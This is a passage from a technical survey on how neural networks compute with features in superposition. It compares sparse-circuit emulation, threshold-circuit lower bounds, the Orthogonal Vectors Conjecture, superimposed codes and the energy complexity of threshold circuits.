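The short codes also explain this parameter count. The direct solution needs 2m' connections, one from each AND to each of its two inputs. The compressed network replaces each connection with r² small weights, from every neuron in the input's code to every neuron in the output's code. With r = 64, that is 4,096 weights per original connection. Most weights take few distinct values, so a variable-length encoding needs only a constant number of bits per weight on average. The full description is longer than the counting bound by a factor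 of log m'.

### Emulating sparse circuits

Hänni and colleagues instead start from an arbitrary Boolean circuit with m gates in each layer, each taking at most two inputs. They prove that if at most k gates per layer output 1, a ReLU network of width Õ(m^(2/3)k²) can emulate the circuit, where Õ hides powers of logarithms. For constant k, a network of width n can thus emulate circuits of width Õ(n^(3/2)). The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in m, and the network is twice as deep. The network is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which the circuit meets this sparsity limit.

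Each circuit layer becomes two network layers. One computes the gates with a version of the universal AND construction, restricted to the pairs that the circuit needs. The other cleans up the result before its errors can grow. (A shallow circuit can do without the second layer, because a single layer can compute ANDs of more than two features at once, but then the width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.)

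For universal AND with inputs already in superposition, the paper's abstract gives a width of Õ(m^(2/3)), but its theorem gives Õ(√m/ε²). A rough calculation supports the abstract. In the random-subset layer, each neuron reads about m/√n features, up to logarithmic factors. If each reading has an error of about 1/√n with a random sign, the errors add up to about √m/n^(3/4), which is small only when n exceeds m^(2/3).

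Both widths are larger than necessary. The theorem lets us choose how to store the inputs, so we can represent each feature by the set of neurons it would connect to. Each entry of the stored vector is then the number of active features connected to that neuron. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU reproduces the layer for uncompressed inputs, whose width is only polylogarithmic in m. If the feature directions are given and the number of active features is fixed, a dense random layer works, and a corollary in the same paper allows m to be any polynomial in n. Superposed inputs therefore add little to the width needed for universal AND. The width needed to emulate a circuit comes from compressing the outputs again and removing their errors.

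The error-correction layer gives each feature a random set of about √(n/k) neurons, with a random sign for each. It reads every feature from the noisy vector and writes it onto its set. Each neuron then passes through a staircase built from ReLUs, which rounds any value within 1/3 of an integer between −2 and 2 to that integer. A neuron receives readings from about m/√(kn) features. If each reading is off by at most ε and the signs are random, the total error is around

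ε·√(m/√(kn)),

and rounding works as long as this stays below 1/3. Suppose k is constant and ε is about 1/√n. The condition then allows m to grow up to order n^(3/2), which is the exponent in the theorem.

Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around the activation vectors of the smallest GPT-2 model, within which small changes to a vector hardly affect the output. Hänni and colleagues cite this as evidence of error correction in language models, but they consider it weak because a network could have such plateaus for other reasons.

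### Why the exponents differ

Borobia and colleagues attribute the gap between n^(3/2) and nearly n² to the constructions' different requirements for their readings. The error-correction layer starts from ε-linearly represented features, and by the earlier rank argument ε cannot be much smaller than 1/√n when features far outnumber neurons. At that ε, the rounding step's tolerance limits m to about n^(3/2). Adler and Shavit instead apply a threshold after each stage, which can recover the correct bits exactly from inexact readings.

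Suppose each feature's code uses A neurons with random signs. Two features that share one neuron interfere by 1/A, so ε must be at least 1/A. Each neuron combines readings of mA/n features. If we know only that each reading has an error of at most 1/A, the errors can add up to about √(m/(nA)), so m can be at most of order nA. Longer codes raise this limit until A reaches √n. Beyond that, ε stops falling because it cannot go below about 1/√n, but each neuron has to read more features as A grows. The best limit is therefore n·√n = n^(3/2).

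By the same criterion, codes of log n neurons would allow only about n log n features, because a single collision gives an error of 1/log n. But collisions are rare, and most readings are exactly 0. Unlike a bound on the largest error, Adler and Shavit's noise calculation accounts for this, and it gives n²/log² n features.

Thresholds alone don't explain the difference between the two constructions, because the error-correction layer also rounds its neurons. If nothing goes wrong, that layer's output is an exact sum of codes. But the proof carries forward only a bound on the reading errors, and the layer uses codes long enough to make that bound small. The exponent 3/2 limits this way of composing layers, and Adler and Shavit's construction shows that other networks can exceed it.

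At realistic widths the order could be reversed. With all constants set to 1, n²/log² n exceeds n^(3/2) only above n = 5,500 if the logarithms are natural, or n = 65,536 if they are binary. The n^(3/2) result also omits logarithmic factors, so we can't tell from these formulas which construction would do better at the width of a current language model.

### The same square root in threshold circuits

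For a single output that must be correct on every input, the counting bounds were about 2^N/N gates of fan-in two and about √(2^N/N) threshold gates. Every function of N variables has circuits that match both bounds up to constant factors. Nechiporuk and Lupanov constructed the ones with threshold gates.

A simpler circuit, larger than the optimum by a factor of about 3√N, shows where the square root comes from. For N = 20, write the function's 2²⁰ values into a table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The first ten input bits give the row number p, and the other ten give the column number q. The circuit has three layers:

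- 2,048 gates compare p and q with every possible row and column number. The gate for row P outputs 1 when p ≥ P, and the gate for column Q outputs 1 when q ≥ Q.
- 1,024 gates, one for each row, look up the entry in column q. This entry equals the row's first entry plus all the changes between neighbouring entries up to column q, so it is a weighted sum of the column comparisons with weights +1, −1 and 0. The gate for row P adds the output of the comparison p ≥ P and subtracts that of p ≥ P + 1, a difference of 1 in the correct row and 0 elsewhere. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds 3/2.
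- One gate outputs 1 if any of the row gates does.

The circuit has 3,073 gates, compared with about 52,000 of fan-in two. However, each row gate has up to 1,024 weights for the table entries, so the middle layer can have a million wires. The table is as large as before, but its entries are now stored in a square matrix of weights instead of in the gates, and a million entries take up only a thousand rows.

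Adler and Shavit's construction makes the same exchange. Up to constant factors, the costs compare as follows:

| Task | Gates, fan-in two | Gates, large fan-in | Wires, fan-in two | Wires, large fan-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of N bits | 2^N/N | √(2^N/N) | 2^N/N | 2^N/N |
| m' ANDs, at most two active inputs | m' | √m' log m' | m' | m' log² m' |

The number of wires stays the same in the first row and grows in the second, because each connection between features becomes r² connections between neurons. Both cases use far fewer neurons, but neither reduces the number of parameters.

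The older method can also solve a simple case of the superposition problem. Suppose exactly one of 2²⁰ features is active, and its number is stored as 20 bits. Permuting the features then takes 20 table lookups, one for each bit of the feature's new number. The lookups share their comparison gates, so the circuit has 2,048 + 20 × 1,024 + 20 = 22,548 gates, far fewer than there are features. Its tables hold 21 million bits, slightly more than the 19.5 million that the counting bound requires for an arbitrary permutation. With circuits of optimal size for each bit, the number of gates is of order √(m log m), so for one active feature, theorems from the 1960s and 1970s already match the order of Adler and Shavit's lower bound on neurons.

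### What the new codes add

This lookup circuit fails as soon as two features are active. In binary, the codes 01 and 10 for features 1 and 2 add to 11, which is the code for feature 3. A circuit designer could avoid this collision by reserving a separate block of bits for each active feature and building k copies of the lookup. But a feature's contribution would then depend on which block it occupied, so it would have no fixed direction in the layer.

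With short random codes, a feature adds the same vector whatever else is active, and the network can still separate the sum. The outputs have the same form as the inputs, so layers can be stacked without a conversion step. The older constructions don't address how to separate summed codes, because their gates compute exact bits and their codes never have to be summed. The noise calculation, also specific to the new setting, shows how the width depends on code length and on how often each feature appears, and it identifies the inputs for which a single method is not enough.

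Trained networks may use some of these mechanisms. Adler and Shavit report that the method for light inputs, which gives each AND its own code, emerges in toy networks trained with ordinary gradient descent, citing a paper they wrote with Alistarh, *Towards combinatorial interpretability of neural computation* (2025). They don't report this for the methods for heavy and mixed inputs. Adler and Shavit had designed the mechanism they were looking for, so an independent replication would be useful.

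The loss function also seems to matter. Borobia and colleagues describe work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained a small network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The network represented each feature with a sparse code over the neurons and decoded it with a linear readout.

Borobia and colleagues trained networks with 400 neurons and 800 features under both losses, and calculated how many features could be active before some feature became impossible to read with a threshold. The limit was about 10 with the fourth-power loss, one with the squared loss, and 8 for untrained random codes. Both constructions in this section begin by reading individual features while at least two are active, so they could not use the squared-loss codes.

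## What the sparsity assumption contributes

Every construction so far fails when too many features are active. Newgas attributes the saving to weight reuse, because unrelated calculations rarely coincide when few features are active and so can share the same weights. Most classical lower bounds require a network to be right on all 2^m inputs. Comparing that requirement with the sparse case shows how much the saving depends on sparsity and which of those bounds still apply when inputs are sparse.

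### Threshold readout of every pattern

Consider a layer with n neurons and m' output features, each with a threshold readout. The value vᵢ = rᵢ·h − bᵢ is positive when feature i is active and negative when it is not. Each readout is a list of n weights and a bias, so it has n + 1 coordinates. If n + 1 is less than m', the readouts are linearly dependent, which means that there are coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, with

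c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … = 0

for every activation vector h. Now take the pattern in which exactly the features with positive coefficients are active. Positive coefficients then multiply positive values and negative coefficients multiply negative values, so the sum is greater than zero. No activation vector can produce this pattern. If all 2^m' patterns occur, the layer therefore needs at least m' − 1 neurons, and superposition saves at most one.

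This argument uses only elementary linear algebra and requires no assumption about how the network computes h, so depth and precision do not help. The parabola code, which lets a million features be read from two neurons, works only because it does not need to produce most of the patterns.

With k-sparse patterns, the same argument gives a much smaller lower bound on the number of neurons. If n is less than 2k, the readouts of any 2k + 1 features are linearly dependent, and either the positive or the negative coefficients in that dependence number at most k. We can assume it is the positive ones, changing every sign if necessary. The impossible pattern then has at most k active features, so it is admissible, and the layer fails on it. The layer therefore needs at least 2k neurons, however many features there are.

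The polynomial code of Li and colleagues uses exactly 2k neurons, so this bound cannot be improved. Their code assumes exactly k active features, but adding k dummy features lets it handle cases where fewer are active. For a million features, the minimum is 40 neurons if at most 20 features are active, and about a million if up to half can be. Most of that reduction requires extreme precision, as the earlier calculation for the polynomial code showed.

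### ANDs on all inputs

The ANDs of m' pairs with no feature in common can take all 2^m' patterns, so the argument applies to them directly. When pairs share features, many patterns never occur, and threshold readouts can recover the ANDs even from a layer that merely copies its m inputs, using xᵢ + xⱼ > 3/2 for each pair. This gives all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs correctly on every input with only m neurons, but the readouts perform all the computation of the ANDs.

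Linear readout rules out this trick. The m' products xᵢxⱼ are linearly independent functions on the full set of inputs, so n must be at least m' for the readings to be exact. We can extend this to readings with errors by a short calculation of our own that uses only standard Fourier analysis of Boolean functions.

Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. For each reading and each pair (a, b) on the list, average the reading times sₐs_b over all 2^m inputs. This gives an m' × m' matrix with three properties:

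- If the readings were exact, the matrix would have 1/4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
- Its rank is at most n, because each reading is a weighted sum of n neurons plus a constant, and the constant averages to zero.
- If every reading is within ε of the true value, the squared deviations from the exact matrix add up to at most ε² in each row, because the products sₐs_b are orthonormal functions.

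A matrix of rank n differs from the exact one by a total squared deviation of at least (m' − n)/16. This total is at most m'ε², so

n ≥ (1 − 16ε²)·m'.

For ε = 0.1, a layer needs at least 84% as many neurons as ANDs. Computing all the ANDs of a million features therefore takes at least 4.2 × 10¹¹ neurons, whereas about 47,000 random-sign neurons were enough when at most two features were active. The bound vanishes at ε = 1/4 because a readout of the inputs alone achieves that error. It depends only on the average squared error over uniformly random inputs, so the failure on dense inputs is not confined to a few of them.

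### The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture

Adler and Shavit give a different reason to think that sparsity is necessary. They state that a single layer could compute 2-AND on all inputs with o(m'/log m') neurons (a number that grows more slowly than m'/log m') only if the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is false, citing a personal communication from the complexity theorist Ryan Williams.

The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide, given N vectors of d bits, whether any two have inner product zero, meaning that no position is 1 in both. Comparing all pairs takes about N²d steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm is substantially faster once the vectors are moderately long: for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in N^(2−ε) steps when d = c log N. This conjecture follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long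 it takes to solve Boolean satisfiability.

*The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2024) connects the conjecture to threshold circuits. It considers the case where the disjointness matrix is a weighted sum of r equality matrices. The disjointness matrix has a row and a column for every d-bit vector, and an entry is 1 exactly when its row and column vectors have inner product zero. In an equality matrix, every row and column has a label, and an entry is 1 exactly when its row and column labels match. An exact threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum equals a target, produces an equality matrix. If the gate tests whether α·x + β·y = t, the row label is α·x and the column label is t − β·y.

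A sum of this kind gives a fast algorithm for counting the orthogonal pairs among N vectors. For each equality matrix, we can count the pairs with matching labels by sorting, which takes about N log N steps instead of N². Adding the r counts with their weights gives the number of orthogonal pairs. If r grows more slowly than every exponential in d, then for d = c log N, r grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N, and the algorithm runs in nearly linear time. Williams constructs the sum for long vectors by finding one for short vectors by brute force, splitting the long vectors into short blocks, and multiplying the sums for the blocks together. This works because two vectors are disjoint exactly when they are disjoint in every block.

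Adler and Shavit's paper does not include the exact statement for 2-AND or its proof, but the factor of log m' suggests a derivation. Suppose a decoder can tell from the outputs of a layer of n threshold gates whether any of the ANDs x₁∧y₁, …, x_d∧y_d is true. *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions*, an earlier paper by Williams, quotes two facts from Hansen and Podolskii. A threshold gate is a sum of polynomially many exact threshold gates, and the AND of several exact threshold gates is itself an exact threshold gate. Each combination of outputs of the n gates can therefore be written as a sum of 2^O(n log d) exact threshold gates, and so can the sum of all combinations for which no AND is true. That sum is the disjointness matrix. If n is o(d/log d), the number of equality matrices is subexponential and the conjecture is false.

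Adler and Shavit also do not say which readout they have in mind. With linear readout, the calculation above rules out superposition without any conjecture. With a separate threshold for each AND, the claim cannot be right for lists of many overlapping pairs, because copying the inputs already takes far fewer than m'/log m' neurons without refuting anything. They seem most likely to mean the version with disjoint pairs and an arbitrary decoder.

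As far as we can tell, that version does not need the conjecture either. Williams mentions a theorem of Chattopadhyay, Lovett and Vinyals about procedures that decide disjointness by testing whether some function of x equals some function of y. Such a procedure needs at least on the order of d tests. A threshold gate compares a number computed from x with a number computed from y. Both numbers have on the order of d log d bits, so a binary search for the first bit where they differ takes on the order of log d tests. Evaluating n gates this way takes on the order of n log d tests, so n must be at least of order d/log d.

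Williams shows that if the conjecture holds, two-layer circuits of exact threshold gates need exponentially many gates to compute whether two vectors share a 1. Nobody can currently prove this without assuming the conjecture.

It is unclear how far the conjecture can be relied on. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (Choudhury, Limaye and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of it for restricted models. Formulas need on the order of N²d gates, which is optimal, and circuits made only of AND and OR gates need nearly N² gates to solve the negated problem. Williams is more sceptical of the usual form, in which d = c log N. Using computer searches, he expressed the 32-row disjointness matrix for 5-bit vectors as a sum of only five equality matrices. Applied in blocks, this sum gives an algorithm that counts orthogonal pairs in about N·1.38^d steps, and he thinks further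 progress of this kind could refute the conjecture.

### One layer on dense inputs

On dense inputs, even a network with a single output is difficult to analyze. *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* considers one layer of threshold gates or ReLUs with an exact linear readout. It proves that for every exponent K, some function in NP (the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) needs more than m^K threshold gates, and the same holds for ReLUs. Williams proves that a single function needs more than any polynomial number only for a class slightly larger than NP. No one has proved such a bound for a simple explicit function, although Roychowdhury, Orlitsky and Siu pointed out the gap for threshold gates in 1994.

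This difficulty disappears when k is constant. Only about m^k/k! inputs are k-sparse, and a lookup table with one neuron per input can compute any function of them. A lower bound of m^K neurons with K > k is therefore impossible.

Alman and Li (2025), in *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum*, give a further sign that the dense case is hard. They study how many wires a linear circuit needs to multiply a vector by an M × M matrix through one intermediate layer. For the Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are the parities of inner products written as 1 and −1, the conjecture implies that, for some positive c, every such circuit needs M^(1+c) wires. The best unconditional lower bound is only of order M log M.

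Alman and Li also show why doing better would be hard. Proving the larger bound would imply that linear readout of inner-product parity needs exponentially many exact threshold gates in one layer, which would settle a version of the 1994 problem. The conjecture predicts a lower bound on wires, which would imply a lower bound on gates.

### Parity with few active inputs

Parity, which is hard for AND and OR gates at any fixed depth, becomes much easier on sparse inputs. In the two-layer threshold circuit described earlier, gate gⱼ outputs 1 when at least j inputs are active. If at most k inputs are active, all gates after the first k always output 0, and we can remove them. For k = 4, the remaining gates give:

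| Active inputs | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ | g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four neurons with an exact linear readout are enough, whether there are a thousand inputs or a million. With five active inputs, the sum is 0, which is wrong. Baldi and Venkatesh describe the general construction for symmetric functions, which depend only on the number of active inputs. As that number goes from 0 to k, the function's value can change at most k times, so k gates are enough.

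Sparsity also removes the hardness for AND and OR gates, although the circuit is larger. The main step is to test whether at least k inputs are active. The obvious circuit has one AND for every set of k inputs, or 4.1 × 10¹⁰ of them for k = 4 and m = 1,000. Perfect hashing uses far fewer. It sorts the inputs into k buckets at random, takes the OR of each bucket, and takes the AND of the k results. This AND is 1 exactly when every bucket contains an active input, which requires at least k active inputs. The circuit repeats this with enough different sortings that, for every set of k inputs, at least one sorting puts them all in different buckets. It then takes the OR of all the results.

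For k = 4, a random sorting separates four given inputs with probability 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. By a union bound, 249 sortings are enough to separate every set of four among 1,000 inputs, so the test takes 1,246 gates. Combining the tests for one, two, three and four active inputs gives a circuit for parity with about 1,600 AND and OR gates. Newman, Ragde and Wigderson studied this connection between perfect hashing and circuits for threshold functions in 1990.

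The number of sortings grows roughly like eᵏ, because a random sorting into k buckets rarely separates k inputs. With k² buckets, a random sorting separates them more than half the time, and about k·log₂m sortings are enough. We must then test whether at least k of the k² buckets are nonempty, but the computation this requires no longer depends on m. A similar choice of probabilities matters for superposition.

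Sparsity also removes a lower bound from an earlier section. A network needs at least 1,023 neurons to read all 2²⁰ parities of 20 bits on every possible input, even with thresholds. If at most two of the bits are active, there are only 211 possible inputs, and a lookup table with 211 neurons gives every parity exactly.

### Slice functions

Circuit theorists have also studied the set of inputs with exactly k active bits, which they call a slice. A slice function is 0 when fewer than k bits are active and 1 when more than k are, so only its values on the slice can vary. Berkowitz observed in 1982 that negation is almost unnecessary for these functions. When exactly k bits are active, bit i is inactive if and only if at least k of the others are active. Threshold tests can therefore replace every NOT gate with a modest increase in circuit size. Lower bounds are usually easier to prove for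 circuits without negation, and for slice functions, strong bounds of this kind carry over to ordinary circuits.

Fixing the number of active inputs does not by itself make functions easy to compute. Chmel summarizes work by Chukhin, Kulikov, Mihajlin and Smirnova that encodes logical formulas as strings in which exactly half the bits are 1. Assuming a strong hypothesis about satisfiability, they obtain an explicit monotone function that needs nearly exponentially many AND and OR gates. Of the roughly one million 20-bit strings, 184,756 have exactly half their bits set to 1, while only 190 have exactly two. Easy computation thus depends on having few admissible inputs, which a fixed number of active bits guarantees only when that number is small.

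### Superimposed codes and group testing

The closest precursor of feature directions is the superimposed code, for which Kautz and Singleton gave explicit constructions in 1964. Each item has a codeword of 0s and 1s, and a group of items is represented by the OR of their codewords. *Achievable Rates and Algorithms for Group Testing with Runlength Constraints* defines these codes as those in which, among any k codewords, each has a 1 in some position where the other k − 1 all have a 0.

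That paper (2022) also allows a minimum spacing between the 1s in a codeword, which we can set to zero here. If at most k − 1 items are active, every inactive item has a position that no active item turns on, so we can tell that it is inactive.

Group testing uses the same codes. A laboratory that expects few positive samples can mix many samples in each test and rule out every sample that appears in a negative mixture. *A single-photon sampling architecture for solid-state imaging* (2012) applies the idea to image sensors, where many pixels share a few timing circuits. It also gives the classical bounds of D'yachkov and Rykov, which state that identifying up to k active items among m takes at least on the order of k² log m / log k tests, and that on the order of k² log m tests are enough.

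These bounds nearly match those that Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 for features stored as sums of directions. Their theorem does not follow directly from the older one, because directions add instead of combining by OR and can have arbitrary real entries. Its dependence on k, however, was already known.

Kautz and Singleton's construction even works for sums. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017) explains that it starts from a Reed–Solomon code, which represents each item by the values of a polynomial. For a million features, we can use polynomials of degree at most two with coefficients modulo 101, of which there are 101³ = 1,030,301. We arrange the neurons in 41 groups of 101. The feature with polynomial p turns on neuron p(a) in group a, so its code has 41 neurons. Two different polynomials of degree at most two agree at no more than two points, so two codes share at most two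 neurons.

If we read each feature by averaging over its code, as Adler and Shavit do, an active feature reads as at least 1. With 20 active features, an inactive one reads as at most 40/41, so a threshold separates the two cases on every 20-sparse input, though the margin is only 1/41. Subtracting 20/41 from every reading also puts each within 20/41 (just under 1/2) of its true value. By our calculation, this takes 4,141 neurons with codes built by a method from 1964, while the random construction of Garg and colleagues needed about 103,000 for ε = 1/2.

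In the worst case, these codes stop saving space once k is large enough. *An Efficient Algorithm for Group Testing with Runlength Constraints* (2024) cites a proof that once k reaches 1.157√m, the shortest superimposed code has length m, the same as giving each item its own position. For a million items, this happens at k = 1,157, or about 0.1% of the items.

### The cost of more active features

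Superimposed codes only store features, while Adler and Shavit's network also has to compute with them. Its main construction allows only two active features. To handle up to k, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network and randomly include each input in each copy with probability 1/2. A copy that receives more than two active inputs shuts off. The method works if, for every set of k active features and every pair among them, some copy contains that pair and none of the other k − 2.

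This condition closely resembles the one for superimposed codes, except that copies replace positions and pairs replace single items. A given copy satisfies it with probability 2^(−k), so the number of copies grows like k·2^k·log m. Adler and Shavit conclude that superposition remains possible for k up to order log m', and they list the exponential growth in k among the limitations of their results.

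The exponential factor comes from the probability of 1/2, which puts about half of the active features into every copy. If each input instead enters a copy with probability 2/k, a copy contains two active features on average. It then satisfies the condition with probability (2/k)²(1 − 2/k)^(k−2), which is at least about 0.54/k². The number of copies needed falls to order k³ log m. For a million features, we estimate:

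| Active features | Copies with probability 1/2 | Copies with probability 2/k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,100 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 130,000 | 19,000 |
| 20 | 250 million | 160,000 |

Adler and Shavit do not consider this change, and someone would have to check that the shut-off mechanism and the distribution of inputs to copies still work. If they do, superposition would remain possible for k up to roughly m'^(1/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. At this size, even 19,000 copies of a large network are far too many, so the improvement matters only for the theory.

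The methods discussed so far depend on k in very different ways:

| Method | Growth with k | Correct on |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold readout, any encoder | 2k | every sparse input |
| Compressed sensing, iterative decoder | k log(m/k) | every sparse input |
| Superimposed codes | k² log m | every sparse input |
| Circuit emulation by Hänni and colleagues | k² | nearly every sparse input |
| Adler and Shavit's copies | k·2^k·log m | every sparse input |
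| The same with probability 2/k | k³ log m | every sparse input |

The first three rows give the number of neurons needed to store features, and the other rows give the factor by which computing with those features widens the network. No known result shows that an exponential factor is necessary. Adler and Shavit prove their lower bounds with only two active features, so those bounds do not grow with k. Hänni and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by allowing errors on a negligible fraction of inputs. For networks that must be right on every sparse input, the strongest known growth in k is the factor of k²/log k in Garg and colleagues' bound for features stored as sums of directions.

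## Threshold circuits with few active gates

Sparsity has so far been a condition on the inputs, but circuit theorists had already studied it as a property of the gates. In a typical threshold circuit, about half of the gates output 1 during a computation, whereas only about 1% of the brain's neurons fire. One reason may be energy use, since a single spike uses about 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP, which supplies energy to cells, and a silent neuron uses far less. Theorists had designed their circuits to minimize size and depth. Uchizawa, Douglas and Maass (2006) wanted a theory that fits the brain better, so in *Energy Complexity and Entropy of Threshold Circuits* they proposed minimizing the number of gates that output 1 instead.

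### Energy and entropy

The energy of a circuit is the largest number of gates that output 1 on any single input. Uchizawa and colleagues also define an average energy for random inputs. The state of a circuit is the list of its gates' outputs, and the circuit's entropy is the Shannon entropy of this state when the input is random. The largest possible entropy, H, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states that occur.

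A circuit with s gates, energy e and entropy H has at most about s^e states, so e is at least about H/log₂ s. Uchizawa and colleagues prove that any circuit with entropy H has an equivalent circuit with at most 2^H gates and energy at most H + 1. If H is of order log N for N input bits, the new circuit has polynomial size and logarithmic energy.

The proof turns the circuit into a decision tree that tests the gates one at a time, each after the gates it depends on. Each path fixes the outputs of the gates already tested, so the next gate becomes a threshold test on the input bits alone. Each leaf corresponds to a state, so there are at most 2^H leaves. A path goes right when a test gives 1 and left when it gives 0. Negating a test swaps its two branches, and the tests to negate can be chosen so that no path goes right more than H times. Each test then becomes a gate again, with strong extra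 weights that keep it at 0 unless the input's path reaches it. The active gates are those at which the input's path goes right, plus possibly the output gate.

Parity shows how much this can save. The two-layer circuit for the parity of 1,023 bits has 1,024 gates, and all of them output 1 when every bit is active. Its state depends only on the number of active bits, so it has 1,024 states and H = 10. By our calculation, the method gives different circuits depending on the order of the tests:

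| Circuit for parity of 1,023 bits | Gates | Depth | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Tests in binary-search order | 1,024 | 11 | 11 |
| Tests in increasing order | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2 |

In the last circuit, each gate tests for one possible number of active bits and silences all later gates if it finds it.

Energy is informative only together with size, because a lookup table with exponentially many gates can compute any Boolean function with energy 2. Uchizawa and colleagues note that the standard circuits for symmetric functions, comparing two numbers, and selecting a bit by its address all have entropy of order log N. In 2006 they knew of no functions that had polynomial-size threshold circuits but were proven to have none with entropy that low.

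Low entropy also makes a shallow circuit possible. The first layer performs all the tests in the tree at once, the second has a gate for each path that ends in output 1, and the third is an OR. This circuit has at most about 2·2^H gates, so any polynomial-size threshold circuit of entropy O(log N) can be converted to a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth three, however deep it was. However, the new circuit can have high energy, because its first layer also performs tests that are not on the input's path through the tree.

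### The rank inequality

Uchizawa and Abe (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, relate energy to the rank of a matrix. Take a function of 2N bits and split its input into two halves, x and y. The communication matrix has a row for each x and a column for each y, and each entry is the function's value on that pair. Approximate rank and sign rank allow the entries to change, but here the rank is that of the exact matrix, with arithmetic modulo 2. For a circuit with s gates, depth d, energy e ≥ 10 and integer weights between −w and w, they prove

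log₂(rank) ≤ e·d·(log₂ s + log₂ w + log₂ N).

To see why, suppose we know which gates are active. Each gate then receives known values from the other gates, so it only tests whether some sum α·x + β·y exceeds a constant. The term α·x takes at most 2Nw + 1 values. Once we fix its value, the test depends only on y, so the matrix that marks where the gate is active is a sum of at most 2Nw + 1 rectangles, each of rank 1. If j gates must all be active, we multiply their matrices entry by entry, and the product has rank at most (2Nw + 1)^j.

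We also have to express the condition that all other gates, of which there may be millions, are silent. Inclusion–exclusion lets us do this without a separate factor for each gate. For example, "a is active and b is silent" equals "a is active" minus "a and b are both active". In general, the condition that exactly the gates in a set Q are active is an alternating sum, over sets T containing Q, of the conditions that all gates in T are active. Because the energy is at most e, we can leave out every T with e or more gates below the output, so at most about s^e sets remain in each layer. Combining the layers and summing over the possible sets of active gates gives a rank of at most (sNw)^(ed).

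For disjointness (no position is 1 in both x and y), the matrix for N = 1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) and therefore rank 2. Each further position doubles the rank, so it is 2^N in general, and the inequality becomes

s ≥ 2^(N/(ed)) / (Nw).

If depth and energy are both N^(1/3), the exponent N/(ed) is also N^(1/3), so the circuit needs 2^Ω(N^(1/3)) gates, provided that log w grows more slowly than N^(1/3). For N = 10⁶, a circuit with depth 100, energy 100 and weights up to 1,000 needs more than 10²¹ gates. Without the limit on energy, a million AND gates and one output gate are enough.

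Uchizawa and Abe also construct circuits that nearly match the bound. They divide the N positions into (e − 1)(d − 1) blocks and use a separate gate for every nonempty pattern of x within each block. The gate for a pattern B gives weight |B| to the bits of x in B, −|B| to the block's other bits of x, and 1 to the bits of y in B. Its threshold is |B|² + 1, so it outputs 1 exactly when x matches B within the block and y has an active bit in B. At most one gate per block is active. Each layer handles e − 1 blocks, and any active gate turns off all later layers, so the energy is at most e.

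For N = 1,000 and e = d = 11, this takes 100 blocks of ten positions and 102,301 gates. The direct circuit has only 1,001 gates, but up to 1,000 of them can be active at once. The lower bound is trivial at this size, because 2^(N/(ed)) is only about 300 before we divide it by 1,000w.

The inequality also gives no useful bound for parity, whose matrix has rank 2. Uchizawa proved a different exponential bound for parity, which applies when depth is constant and energy is sub-logarithmic.

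A similar inequality holds for ReLU and sigmoid networks with a limited number of bits per weight and activation. Energy now counts neurons with nonzero output, and rounding makes a sigmoid neuron output exactly 0 when its input is low enough. In the full version of the paper, Uchizawa and Abe (2021) replace each neuron with threshold gates that find its input sum by binary search. Only gates along the search path can be active. Energy and depth each grow by a factor of order log s + log w + log N, so the upper bound on log₂(rank) becomes

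O(e·d·(log s + log w + log N)³).

Here w is 2^(2b) for b-bit numbers. Uchizawa and Abe (2024), in *Trade-Offs Between Energy and Depth of Neural Networks*, interpret these inequalities as a trade-off in which, if size and precision are limited, a deeper network can compute the same function with fewer active neurons.

### Active gates and active features

We know of no work that connects energy complexity with superposition, so the comparison below is our own. Hänni and colleagues cite no paper on energy complexity. Uchizawa and Abe mention sparse coding and sparse autoencoders but cite no paper on superposition. Shi and colleagues do not include circuit complexity among the search terms for their survey.

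Each gate in the Boolean circuits that Hänni and colleagues emulate computes one feature. On admissible inputs, at most k gates are active in each layer, so at most kL are active in a circuit with L layers. Such a circuit has low energy as defined in *New Bounds for Energy Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2018), whose definition applies to circuits with any type of gate. The circuit cannot contain many NOT gates, because the negation of a rarely active feature is nearly always active.

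When a narrow network emulates the circuit, more neurons than features are active. How many depends on the construction. We estimated the following figures from the layers described earlier, with two active features that form one of the ANDs, except in the trained network, which has three:

| Layer | ANDs | Neurons | Active neurons | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per AND | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰% |
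| Random subsets | 5 × 10¹¹ | 855,000 | 1,600 | 0.2% |
| Random signs | 5 × 10¹¹ | 47,000 | 12,000 | 25% |
| Short random codes | 10⁶ | 750,000 | 64 | 0.009% |
| Newgas's trained network | 4,950 | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |

Only the layers with both positive and negative weights are densely active. In the error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, k active features occupy at most about √(kn) of the n neurons, which is a small share when n is large.

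The figure for short codes depends on how the network implements its threshold. The ReLU in Adler and Shavit's expression, 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), is active whenever y is 0, so nearly every neuron in that layer would count as active. The equivalent expression 2y − ReLU(2y − 1) avoids this because its ReLU is inactive when y is 0.

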